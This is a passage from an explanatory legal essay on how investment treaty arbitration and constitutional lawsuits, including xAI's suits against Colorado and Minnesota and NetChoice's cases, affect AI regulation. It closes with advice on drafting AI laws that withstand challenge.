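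5. **Damages.** Tribunals try to put the investor in the position it would have been in without the breach, which can include many years of lost profits.
6. **Enforcement.** More than 150 countries must treat the financial part of an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own courts. A committee can annul it only on narrow grounds. The investor can then pursue the government's commercial assets abroad, but usually not its embassies or military property.

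A claim over outright seizure can be fairly simple. In an award published in June 2026, a tribunal ordered Ukraine to pay two Dutch investors $71 million for renationalising their shares in an aluminium business, as Mealey's reported in *Dutch Investors Win $71M In Aluminum Action Against Ukraine* (2026). Regulation causes harder disputes, because the treaty standard of fair and equitable treatment has no close equivalent in American takings law and can entitle an investor to full compensation for a partial loss.

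### The record of oil, mining, tobacco and telecoms

| Case | Government measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Burlington v. Ecuador* | Oil levy of up to 99%, then takeover of the oil fields | $379.8 million (2017), less $41.8 million for environmental and other damage |
| *Perenco v. Ecuador* | The same | $448.8 million (2019), later cut to about $412 million; Ecuador won $54.4 million for environmental damage |
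| *Tethyan v. Pakistan* | Refusal of a mining lease | About $5.8 billion, including interest (2019) |
| *Philip Morris v. Australia* | Plain cigarette packets | Claim dismissed (2015) |
| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* | Larger health warnings and one variant per brand | Claim dismissed; company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs (2016) |
| *Huawei v. Sweden* | Ban on its 5G equipment | Hearing in 2024, apparently no published award |

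**Ecuador's levy.** Burlington, an American company, and Perenco, a French-controlled one, were partners in two oil fields in the Amazon. Their contracts with Ecuador contained stabilisation clauses, in which a state promises to protect an investor from later changes in the law. Some of these clauses freeze the rules that apply to a project. Others let the state change the rules but require it to restore the project's economic balance, for example by giving the company a larger share of the output. Ecuador's contracts promised this second kind of protection if taxes changed.

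Oil prices then rose sharply. In 2006 Ecuador began taking half of any revenue from prices above the level at the time of the contract, and in 2007 it raised its share to 99%. If the price had risen from $25 to $85 a barrel, the company would keep $30 of the extra $60 at the first rate and 60 cents at the second. The partners stopped paying, and Ecuador seized their oil to cover the debt. When the partners suspended work in 2009, Ecuador took over the fields.

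The two tribunals judged the same levy differently because the treaties differed. The US–Ecuador treaty largely limited complaints about taxes to expropriation. Burlington's tribunal held that even the 99% rate was not expropriation, because the company had not shown that its business could no longer earn a return. It awarded damages only for the takeover. The France–Ecuador treaty let Perenco also complain of unfair treatment. Its tribunal accepted the 50% rate but held that the 99% rate broke the treaty, because it effectively turned a company with a share in the oil into a paid contractor. A modest levy on AI revenue would be safe under either ruling, but a levy that took nearly all of a data centre's unexpected profits after the government had promised stable taxes would not be safe under the Perenco ruling.

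Tethyan, an Australian company with Canadian and Chilean owners, spent roughly $220 million exploring a copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. In 2011 the province of Balochistan refused it a mining lease. An investment tribunal found that officials had led Tethyan to expect a lease if it met routine requirements. The tribunal based damages on the profits expected from the unbuilt mine, so the award was about 26 times what Tethyan had spent. The International Monetary Fund approved a $6 billion loan to rescue Pakistan's economy in the same month as the award.

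Tethyan pursued Pakistani assets abroad, including a company that owned hotels in New York and Paris, though a court in the British Virgin Islands eventually rejected that attempt. Pakistan settled in 2022 by letting Barrick, the Canadian owner, develop the mine with a half share. The award therefore helped Barrick get back the project that Balochistan had refused. A tribunal that valued a planned AI model in the same way could award an enormous sum. It should be more cautious, though, because demand for a model that does not exist can't be measured in the way that geologists measured the copper at Reko Diq.

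Australia announced in April 2010 that cigarettes would have to come in plain packets. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in February 2011 and then sued under the Hong Kong–Australia investment treaty. The tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company restructured, so it never decided whether plain packets breached the treaty.

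The Uruguay tribunal did rule on the substance, holding that the rules were a reasonable exercise of the state's power to protect health and that a cigarette maker could not expect regulation to stay the same. One arbitrator dissented on the limit of one variant per brand. The ruling would help a government defend AI safety rules that apply to every developer and are based on evidence, though less so if officials had promised a particular company that no such rules were coming.

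In 2020 Sweden barred China's Huawei from its 5G networks on security grounds and ordered operators to remove any Huawei equipment already installed. Swedish courts upheld the ban, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*. In January 2022 Huawei began arbitration under the China–Sweden treaty, arguing that Sweden had discriminated against it, according to The Star's *Huawei takes Sweden to court following 5G ban* (2022). It initially claimed 5.2 billion kronor, about $550 million, according to Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban* (2022).

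Sweden asked the tribunal hearing Huawei's claim over its 5G ban to decide Sweden's preliminary objections first, which could have ended the case early. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reported that the tribunal refused because the objections overlapped with the main dispute. Sweden therefore had to defend the whole case at a hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). An award would be the best available guide to how tribunals will treat bans on foreign technology. Many older treaties have no explicit national security exception, so arbitrators have to decide how far to trust a government that cannot publish its intelligence.

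### Do governments regulate less because they fear claims?

Regulatory chill occurs when a government weakens or drops a rule because it fears being sued. It is hard to measure because nobody records the rules that officials decided not to propose, and a minister who mentions a legal risk may have had other reasons to do nothing.

In some cases, legal claims fairly clearly delayed or weakened regulation. New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the Australian case before requiring plain tobacco packaging, and parliament passed the law only in 2016. In 2009 the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion from Germany over limits on a Hamburg coal plant's use of river water, and the city relaxed the limits in a settlement.

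Broader studies have produced mixed results. Côté's doctoral thesis, *A Chilling Effect?* (2014), found no observable effect on health, safety and environmental rules in countries exposed to such claims. Van Harten and Scott interviewed officials in Ontario, Canada, for *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (2016) and found that ministries had begun to check proposals for trade and investment risks before they became public. Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) found that disputes over tobacco rules could slow other countries' adoption of similar rules.

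These findings are compatible, because a comparison of countries' published rules can miss changes that officials make in private, and a delay of a few years may not show up in a long-run one. The evidence suggests that a pending claim can delay a particular rule in other countries, but there is little sign that treaties stop governments from regulating in general. Many countries adopted plain packets after Philip Morris lost, for example. However, a three-year delay would matter more for AI than for cigarettes, because models change much faster.

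The cost of defending a claim may deter poorer countries more than the law does. Uruguay spent about $10 million defending itself against Philip Morris's claim for roughly $22 million, and had help from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. A small country considering a rule on frontier AI models would face companies with far more money than Philip Morris.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Oil and mining companies need investment treaties because they can't move the deposit. A government offers generous terms before a company invests, but once the company has spent its money on a mine, the government can raise taxes with little fear that the company will leave. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A developer that only sells access to a model has much less to lose, because it can withdraw the service and keep the weights. It may also have no claim under an investment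 treaty. Italy has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but a company that serves Italians from computers in China would struggle to show that it had an investment in Italy.

Data centres are much more like mines, because their owners depend on local electricity, water and permits, and a host government can change the price of all three after construction. Countries competing for data centres have a reason to offer stabilisation clauses, but they should keep them narrow. They could promise stable electricity taxes for ten years, for example, whereas a promise that no new AI law will apply to the site could oblige a government to pay for every safety rule it later adopts. Even a good claim would usually be smaller than a mining company's, because chips lose most of their value within a few years, while Tethyan's planned mine would have operated for about half a century.

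Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and their home countries have few useful treaties with each other or with the richest markets. The US has no treaty allowing these claims with China, Japan, India, the UK, France or Germany. It also has none with the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building very large data centres. China has many more of these treaties, including with most EU countries, so Chinese developers are better placed to challenge European bans if they own assets in Europe.

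An American company could own a foreign data centre through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore or the Netherlands and use that country's investment treaties. It would need to set this up before a dispute is foreseeable, because of the ruling against Philip Morris in the Australian case. AI regulation is already foreseeable almost everywhere, but a tribunal would probably ask whether the company could have foreseen the particular measure in dispute.

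A subsidiary in one EU country is of little use for bringing a treaty claim against another, because the Court of Justice held in *Achmea* (2018) that arbitration clauses in treaties between EU members are contrary to EU law. Investors from outside the EU can still benefit from treaty arbitration. Four EU investors and a Swiss one brought a joint claim against Poland and lost, and a Swedish appeals court then declared the whole award invalid. The Supreme Court of Sweden's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* let the award stand between Poland and the Swiss investor.

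### Treaty limits on demanding source code

Trade agreements can also limit what regulators can demand to see. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each country from demanding another's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators and courts can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

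A regulator investigating one dangerous model could use the North American exception. The exception is less likely to cover a law that made every developer hand over its code before release, because a routine demand hardly seems "specific". The government could answer that it examines each model separately, or rely on the agreement's broad exception for essential security. It is also unclear whether the clause covers model weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense.

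Only another government can bring a case under these clauses, so a developer has to persuade its own government to act, and that government may want similar access at home. In 2023 the US withdrew its support for such a clause in global trade talks, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Legislators can avoid most of the problem by asking for access to a running model and the records of its tests, which is usually what evaluators need. They could then limit demands for code to individual investigations.

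## What a lawsuit achieves without a final win

A pending treaty claim can delay a rule even if the investor eventually loses, and so can an ordinary lawsuit. A developer that never wins a final judgment may still gain:

- **Delay.** A court suspends the law while the case or an appeal is pending.
- **A negotiated pause.** The government agrees not to enforce the law for a time, so the company doesn't have to persuade a judge to grant an injunction.
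- **A rewritten law.** The legislature amends or repeals the law before a court rules on it.
- **Information.** In discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. This is also a risk for the company. A state defending a ban on fake nudes could ask xAI how many its model had produced.
- **A warning.** Other legislatures see how much trouble it is to defend such a law.

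### Choosing which cases to fight

The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) why some litigants gain more from the courts than others, even if the judges are impartial. He contrasted "one-shotters", such as someone injured in a car crash, with "repeat players", such as the driver's insurance company. The injured person needs to win this one case. The insurer has thousands of similar cases, so it can lose some and care more about the rules judges will apply to the rest. It settles the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fights those likely to produce a good one, so over time the published rulings come to favour it.

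AI developers can do the same. Character Technologies settled with Megan Garcia before an appeals court could rule on whether its chatbot's output was speech. But Galanter's argument applies less well to suits against governments, because a state attorney general is also a repeat player, with a permanent legal staff and long experience in the local courts. The attorney general usually has to defend whatever the legislature passed, but the company can still choose which state's law to attack and when, an advantage that mattered a great deal in xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota.

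### *xAI v. Weiser*

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first broad state law against discrimination by AI. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated. Each violation could cost $20,000.

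xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April 2026, 82 days before the law was due to take effect. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company made six constitutional claims:

- Two concerned speech. The law did not count it as discrimination to use AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was therefore forcing it to build the state's views on race into Grok, and to publish statements on a disputed subject.
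- Two concerned interstate trade. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI could be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok to make a decision about a visitor from Denver.
- One was that terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague.
- The last was that the law itself discriminated, in violation of equal protection.

The Justice Department's own complaint was only about equal protection. It alleged that the law compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The state could have answered that the exemption allowed companies to recruit more widely but did not require them to prefer anyone. The department had a better argument in the law's coverage of unintended differences in outcomes, which a nervous company might try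 to avoid by treating groups differently. On speech, Colorado could have said that it was regulating decisions about people, not conversation, and xAI would have answered that it has one model for both.

No judge has ruled on the claims, but on 27 April the court approved an agreement between the parties, set out in Chung's *Minute Order* (2026). Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for carrying out the law. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. It is not limited to violations by xAI, so other developers apparently benefit too.

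Less than two weeks later, the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*. A company that uses automated technology to help make an important decision about someone must say so. If the decision goes against that person, the company must explain the technology's role, as Zweifel-Keegan describes. The person can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

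### How much did the suit cause?

xAI sued, and within five weeks the law it objected to had been replaced. The longer history makes the suit look much less important.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs SB 24-205 "with reservations" |
| June 2024 | Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, say they want to revise it |
| May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and others ask the legislature to delay it until January 2027 |
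| August 2025 | Weiser calls it "really problematic"; a special session delays it from February to June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Polis convenes a working group |
| 17 March 2026 | The group publishes a much narrower draft |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues |
| 27 April 2026 | The court approves the pause |
| 1 May 2026 | Rodriguez and other leading Democrats introduce SB 26-189 |
| 9 May 2026 | The legislature passes it |
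| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs it |

The working group published its draft 23 days before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Rodriguez put the match between the draft and the law at 98%, PYMNTS (2026) reported. The suit can therefore have had very little influence on the new law's content.

The lawsuit may have helped the bill pass. Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite in both the regular and special sessions of 2025. This time, the sponsors pointed out that repealing the old law would make the lawsuit moot, leaving the court nothing to decide, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Rodriguez said he was not happy with the narrower bill and described it as a response to the Trump administration's approach to AI, News From The States reported. He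 also blamed "massive amounts of money" for the old law's defeat, according to the Kiowa County Press (2026).

But the legislators had a strong reason to act without any lawsuit, because their session ended in mid-May and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. The pause may even have reduced the pressure for a deal, since companies had less to fear from another failed session once Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law. So the suit was probably a minor cause of the rewrite. xAI clearly did obtain the pause, though Weiser's low opinion of the law, which xAI's complaint quoted, must have made that easier.

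### Colorado since May

The pause now matters mainly for the new law, since the old one never took effect. When Zweifel-Keegan wrote about SB 26-189 on 20 November, it was still due to start on 1 January 2027. If Colorado adopted its final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to ask for an injunction. If the judge then ruled on 15 March, the state could not punish violations that occurred before 30 March. The agreement would therefore give companies about three months beyond the law's start date.

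xAI's suit was still open in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The company would have to revise its complaint to attack the new law, and may decide that this isn't worthwhile. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that some or all of the original claims may be moot, because the legislature removed many of the provisions they concerned. Colorado has also elected a new attorney general, Jena Griswold, as Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reported. The agreement will bind her as it bound Weiser, because xAI sued the office and not the man, but she may be less willing to extend it.

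Companies are meanwhile asking for more time without going to court. Weiser's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final.

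Colorado's experience has not deterred every other state from regulating AI. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, which began to apply on 1 October 2026, requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

### *X.AI v. Ellison*

In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on nudification tools that almost every legislator had voted for and that the attorney general, Keith Ellison, was proud to defend. It sued only five days before the ban took effect. When the company asked for an emergency order, the judge told both sides to look for an agreement that would keep things as they were until he could hold a hearing. They failed to reach one (Frank, 2026, *Order*), so the ban took effect on 1 August.

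Frank counted xAI's late filing against it each time he refused to suspend the ban. He cited an earlier ruling that challengers could have sued over a different Minnesota law on the day it was enacted. Yet xAI had waited less than three months after the Minnesota ban became law, compared with almost 23 months in Colorado. If Weiser had contested the Colorado suit, he could have made the same objection. xAI would have had a better answer there, because Colorado's leaders kept promising to change the law and the legislature had already postponed it, while Minnesota had given xAI no reason to wait.

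Frank refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September and left the free speech question for later. xAI appealed the same day and disputed that it had delayed. Frank also refused to suspend the ban, but the Eighth Circuit suspended it on 2 October for the length of the appeal.

The ban had applied for two months. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). So the law changed the product before any court had decided whether it was valid, and the state also got some of what it wanted without a final win. xAI has begun suing users who it says evade Grok's safeguards to make nonconsensual sexual images. Those suits may help it argue that it objects to the ban's breadth, not its purpose.

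The timing left xAI worse off than in Colorado, where it never had to stop offering anything. If a company waits to sue until the last week before a law takes effect, the government may refuse to negotiate and the judge may not have time to hear the case properly. Suing on the day the law passes avoids this problem but gives up the chance that the legislature will change the law first.

### NetChoice's record

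No company has sued over enough AI laws to have a meaningful success rate. The closest comparison is the longer record of NetChoice, an association of internet companies, in cases over children's use of social media. The table tracks nine of those cases through the end of 2025 and adds Ohio's successful appeal in June 2026.

| State law | Trial judge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas (2023 law) | Blocked, August 2023 | Blocked permanently, March 2025 |
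| Ohio | Blocked, January 2024 | Blocked permanently, April 2025; state wins on appeal, June 2026 |
| Mississippi | Blocked, July 2024 and June 2025 | Appeals court lifts both orders |
| Utah | Blocked, September 2024 | Still blocked |
| California (addictive feeds) | Mostly allowed, December 2024 | Mostly upheld on appeal, September 2025 |
| Florida (2024 law) | Blocked, June 2025 | Appeals court lets the state enforce it, November 2025 |
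| Tennessee | Allowed, June 2025 | In force |
| Georgia | Blocked, June 2025 | Still blocked |
| Louisiana | Blocked, December 2025 | Still blocked |

NetChoice persuaded trial judges to block seven of the nine laws. Appeals courts then sided with the state on three of those seven, leaving four blocked. NetChoice has therefore been more successful at winning early rulings than at keeping them.

An early win can be valuable even if an appeals court later reverses it. Ohio's law was due to take effect in January 2024, but the state did not win its appeal until 29 months later. The law covers only children under 16, and a child who was 13 when it should have started was 15 by the time of the ruling.

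The reverse happened in Mississippi, where the Supreme Court refused in August 2025 to restore the block on the state's law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favour. NetChoice's members therefore had to obey the law in the meantime. In Tennessee, NetChoice failed because it had not shown irreparable harm, which xAI had also failed to show before Judge Frank.

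A loss on appeal can also encourage the legislatures that a suit was meant to warn. The Ohio ruling also binds federal trial judges in Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, so legislators there now have a model law that will probably survive a challenge. A repeat player in Galanter's sense would consider this risk before appealing, or even before suing. In Ohio, though, the state appealed, and NetChoice could not have stopped it without giving up its victory.

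### What delay is worth

Suppose that obeying a new law would cost a developer $120 million a year, and that a $10 million lawsuit has a 30% chance of suspending the law for 18 months. The suspension would save the developer $180 million, so the expected saving is $54 million, or $44 million after legal costs. Even with a 6% chance of a suspension, the expected saving would exceed the cost of the lawsuit, without counting any benefit from winning the case.

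The result depends heavily on the length of the pause and on what happens when it ends. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Value of a pause | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month pause | 180 | 54 | 44 |
| The same, but the developer has to spend half the money anyway to prepare | 90 | 27 | 17 |
| The same as the first row, but with a 50% risk of $100 million in back penalties | 130 | 39 | 29 |
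| Pause of six months | 60 | 18 | 8 |
| Pause of three months | 30 | 9 | −1 |

Faster hearings make the biggest difference. If courts decided such cases within three months, the developer would lose money by suing only to delay the law. It would still sue if it thought it had a good chance of defeating the law permanently.

If a suspended law turns out to be valid, the government might try to collect back penalties, which are fines for breaking the law during the suspension. At Minnesota's rate of $500,000 per violation, fines for 200 images would total $100 million. With a 50% risk of having to pay, fines for about 590 images would cancel the expected gain. A cautious company might therefore keep obeying the law during the suspension and save nothing.

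It is unclear whether a government that wins can collect penalties that built up during the case. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), the Supreme Court said that a company with reasonable grounds for its challenge should not have to pay them, even if it lost. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens argued that a federal judge's temporary injunction cannot give anyone immunity from later state penalties. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and the Court did not settle the question. xAI's agreement in Colorado is therefore more valuable than an ordinary injunction, because it expressly rules out enforcement over anything that happens during the pause.

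## Whether such lawsuits serve the public, and how to write rules that survive them

An 18-month delay that saves a developer $180 million also leaves the public without a law its representatives passed. The delay hurts the public if the law would have protected people from a dangerous product, but helps if the law would have let officials decide what a chatbot may say about the government.

### The charge of "First Amendment Lochnerism"

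Critics compare today's corporate speech claims to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a 60-hour limit on bakers' working week because it interfered with freedom of contract. Employers used that freedom to challenge labour laws until the Court abandoned the idea in 1937. *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (Kessler and Pozen, 2018) describes the critics' argument that courts are again using a few individual rights to protect the economically powerful from laws meant to help the weak. *The New Lochner* (Shanor, 2016) develops the comparison, and Justice Elena Kagan accused her colleagues in 2018 of "weaponizing the First Amendment" against economic regulation. The legal scholar Lakier stresses that businesses use speech rights to get what they could not win through ordinary politics. xAI's Minnesota suit fits that description well, since only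 one legislator voted against the ban on nudification tools.

Some critics admit that the comparison has limits. Kessler and Pozen think it is probably a stretch to say free speech law now entrenches inequality as directly as the old doctrine did. They also cite historians who found that courts in the *Lochner* period upheld most economic regulation. Kessler adds in *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* that American courts never had an economically neutral free speech tradition to return to, so the critics should present themselves as reformers.

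*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) offers a more radical solution for AI. It argues that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it.

Defenders of the suits begin with the interests of those users. Brown quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his co-authors (2023), who imagine a law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion or climate change. Even if its wording looked neutral, such a law would keep people from hearing arguments that might change their political and moral decisions. Civil liberties groups add that officials with the power to correct a model's opinions will eventually use that power to favour themselves.

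### A slanted model in the name of safety

Suppose a government orders developers to make their chatbots "safe" by removing answers that undermine trust in public institutions, which in practice would remove a lot of criticism of the government. If Atkinson and colleagues are right that chatbot output is not protected speech, the order faces only rational-basis review, and preventing unrest would be reason enough. The developer could still argue that the order was vague or that an agency had exceeded its powers, but a legislature could avoid both arguments by writing its demand clearly. If the output is protected speech, the order discriminates by viewpoint and would almost certainly fail, so this example supports the defenders of such lawsuits.

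In the nearest real example, the FTC cited accuracy instead of safety. Under the policy it proposed in July 2026, a company whose model served "undisclosed ideological objectives" could avoid a charge of deception by disclosing them prominently. The EFF and the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future asked readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, where an editor would have to change the paper's line or print a warning that an agency considered big enough. The groups pointed out that a later FTC could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science. They also relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending book distributors lists of objectionable books, even though the lists had no legal force.

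Groups that rarely agree about regulation opposed the FTC's plan. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warned against a "Federal Truth Commission". ICLE, a law and economics centre that favours a single federal AI policy, argued that bias in an expressive product cannot by itself justify enforcement. It added that the main developers tell users their models make mistakes, so it is hard to say what they have misrepresented.

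The FTC, however, says it is fighting the danger described in the hard case, because it thinks Colorado's discrimination law made companies advance the state's ideology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) would judge both governments by whether they regulate a model's decisions about people or its conversation. Under that test, Colorado may forbid discriminatory lending but not rewrite a chatbot's essays on race, and the FTC may punish a false advertisement but not decide which account of history is accurate.

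The critics still have a good point about private power. A few developers can slant the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive, and the First Amendment gives those people no remedy. ICLE trusts competition, and notes that Google quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticised the chatbot's ideologically charged errors. But those errors were conspicuous, and users may never notice a subtle slant. The EFF and its partners would use competition law against concentration in the industry and require some disclosure. Kessler and Pozen describe an approach that many critics could accept, in which judges recognise that a rule may burden one party's speech and help another's. For example, a rule requiring a developer to publish its chatbot's instructions forces the developer to disclose something it might prefer to keep private, but it also informs users.

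Most of the cases can be sorted by asking whether the rule would treat two models alike if they differed only in their politics. A training cap or a broad tax on AI services would, so a suit against either mainly serves the developer, unless the government chose its target because of the target's opinions. In the Anthropic dispute, one court found that the government had done this and another did not. A duty to remove "dangerous conspiracy theories", which Brown lists beside weapons instructions in an imagined safety mandate, would treat them differently, because officials would have to decide which political claims are dangerous.

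### What the law covers and why

A legislature can avoid many speech claims by regulating what a model does or can do, instead of its viewpoint. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which the ACLU cites, a federal judge in California let a man who had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of the software used to screen applicants.

But speech doesn't become conduct because a state calls it that. Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors as a rule about professional conduct. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) reports that eight justices rejected this defence in *Chiles v. Salazar* for a counsellor who only talks to clients. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "The First Amendment is no word game", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*.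 If a state banned certain advice from a chatbot by calling it a product defect, courts would probably reject that label too. Regulating only conduct and capability therefore leaves a considerable gap, since some harms, such as encouraging a user's delusions, happen entirely through conversation.

Findings and evidence help a government show that a rule is necessary. In 1994, the Supreme Court doubted that local television stations needed a federal law requiring cable companies to carry them, and it sent the case back for more evidence. Three years later, with tens of thousands of pages in the record, it upheld the law five to four in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. Gathering evidence takes time, though, and there may be little evidence of a new risk until someone has been hurt.

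In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) advise legislators who want public reports from companies to ask for facts, connect those facts to the product, and avoid making a company adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They suggest that judges are more suspicious of required statements that make a company's own product look harmful. Courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

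The EFF and its partners think a duty to publish a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything, might survive a lawsuit. The text already exists, so the developer would not have to write a new opinion. They are more doubtful about compulsory benchmark scores, because many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. A report limited to facts whose disclosure is likely to survive a lawsuit may therefore give readers little information about how dangerous a model is.

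### Powers, secrets and conditions

An agency accused of exceeding its powers can answer the claim by pointing to explicit authority in the statute. Congress should name the power, such as refusing permission to release a model, and say whether the agency may change the technical thresholds. Mark and Scher think AI licensing needs new legislation, and worry that ordinary rule-making would still be too slow. A clear grant of power also helps a later official who wants to abuse it, so the statute should state the limits of that power just as clearly.

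Trade secret claims become much weaker if developers report their methods to a regulator in confidence. Hattingh acknowledges that such reporting could satisfy part of the public's interest in training data. The government has to keep its promise of confidentiality, because under *Monsanto*, publishing information after explicitly guaranteeing its secrecy can be a taking. If Congress wants the regulator to be able to warn the public in an emergency, it should say so before developers submit any reports.

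Keeping a report confidential doesn't by itself defeat a claim that it compels speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions on a contested subject. Confidential reports should therefore also stick to facts as far as possible. Their main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the regulator's work. The regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its own conclusions, which compels nobody else to speak.

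If a government announces conditions before companies invest, they have a weaker claim that they expected different ones. Hattingh sees an opportunity to do this with AI, because it is new and companies have few settled expectations about what they may keep secret. The drawback is that models already on the market may escape the strictest duties.

Even early notice can't justify every condition. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, a government may not make a permit or benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to build a larger house by the sea. The state said the house would block the view from the road, and would give them a permit only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court ruled for the couple because it saw no real connection between the blocked view and access to the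 beach. In *Dolan v. Tigard* (1994), it added that such a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects, and in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) it held that permit conditions set by legislatures must meet the same rules as those set by officials.

These cases concern building permits, and the Court has not said whether the same tests apply to a licence for an AI model. A careful drafter would assume that they might. If they do, a licence could require the developer to store model weights securely, because that reduces the risk of theft. It could not require the developer to give universities free computing time, which has nothing to do with the model's dangers, or forbid the developer to criticise the regulator.

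### Courts and taxes

Legislators can use a severability clause to instruct judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Suppose a law contains a licensing requirement that courts would uphold with a probability of 80%, a reporting requirement with 90% and a levy with 95%, and that the three outcomes are independent. If striking down any one of them voided the whole law, the law would survive only 68% of the time. With severability, the government would lose only the parts that courts struck down.

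*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) shows how much it can matter whether a court can remove one part of a law and keep the rest. Congress had banned most automated calls to mobile phones but exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants argued that the exemption discriminated by content. The Supreme Court agreed, but it removed the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls. Removing part of a law may leave one the legislature would never have passed. A drafter should say which parts depend on each other, because a judge won't keep a fragment that makes no sense alone.

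Short deadlines for court review give developers less to gain from delay and also address their complaint that officials can stop a product without a prompt hearing. Congress sent challenges to the TikTok law straight to the D.C. Circuit and allowed 165 days to file them. The Supreme Court issued the final ruling less than nine months after the law passed. But short deadlines may leave judges only weeks to understand disputed technical evidence. A state legislature also can't set deadlines for federal courts, where developers usually prefer to sue.

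Making companies pay a disputed tax before they sue protects public revenue, but the Supreme Court held in *McKesson v. Division of Alcoholic Beverages* (1990) that a state that does this must give them a proper remedy if the tax is unlawful. A legislature should therefore promise interest on refunds, and it might let small developers pay in instalments.

### Promises to investors

Promises of stable laws can be costly for the US government at home as well as for countries that host foreign investors. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. The safest course is not to promise that AI rules will stay the same, although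 some investors will then go elsewhere or demand cheaper land or electricity.

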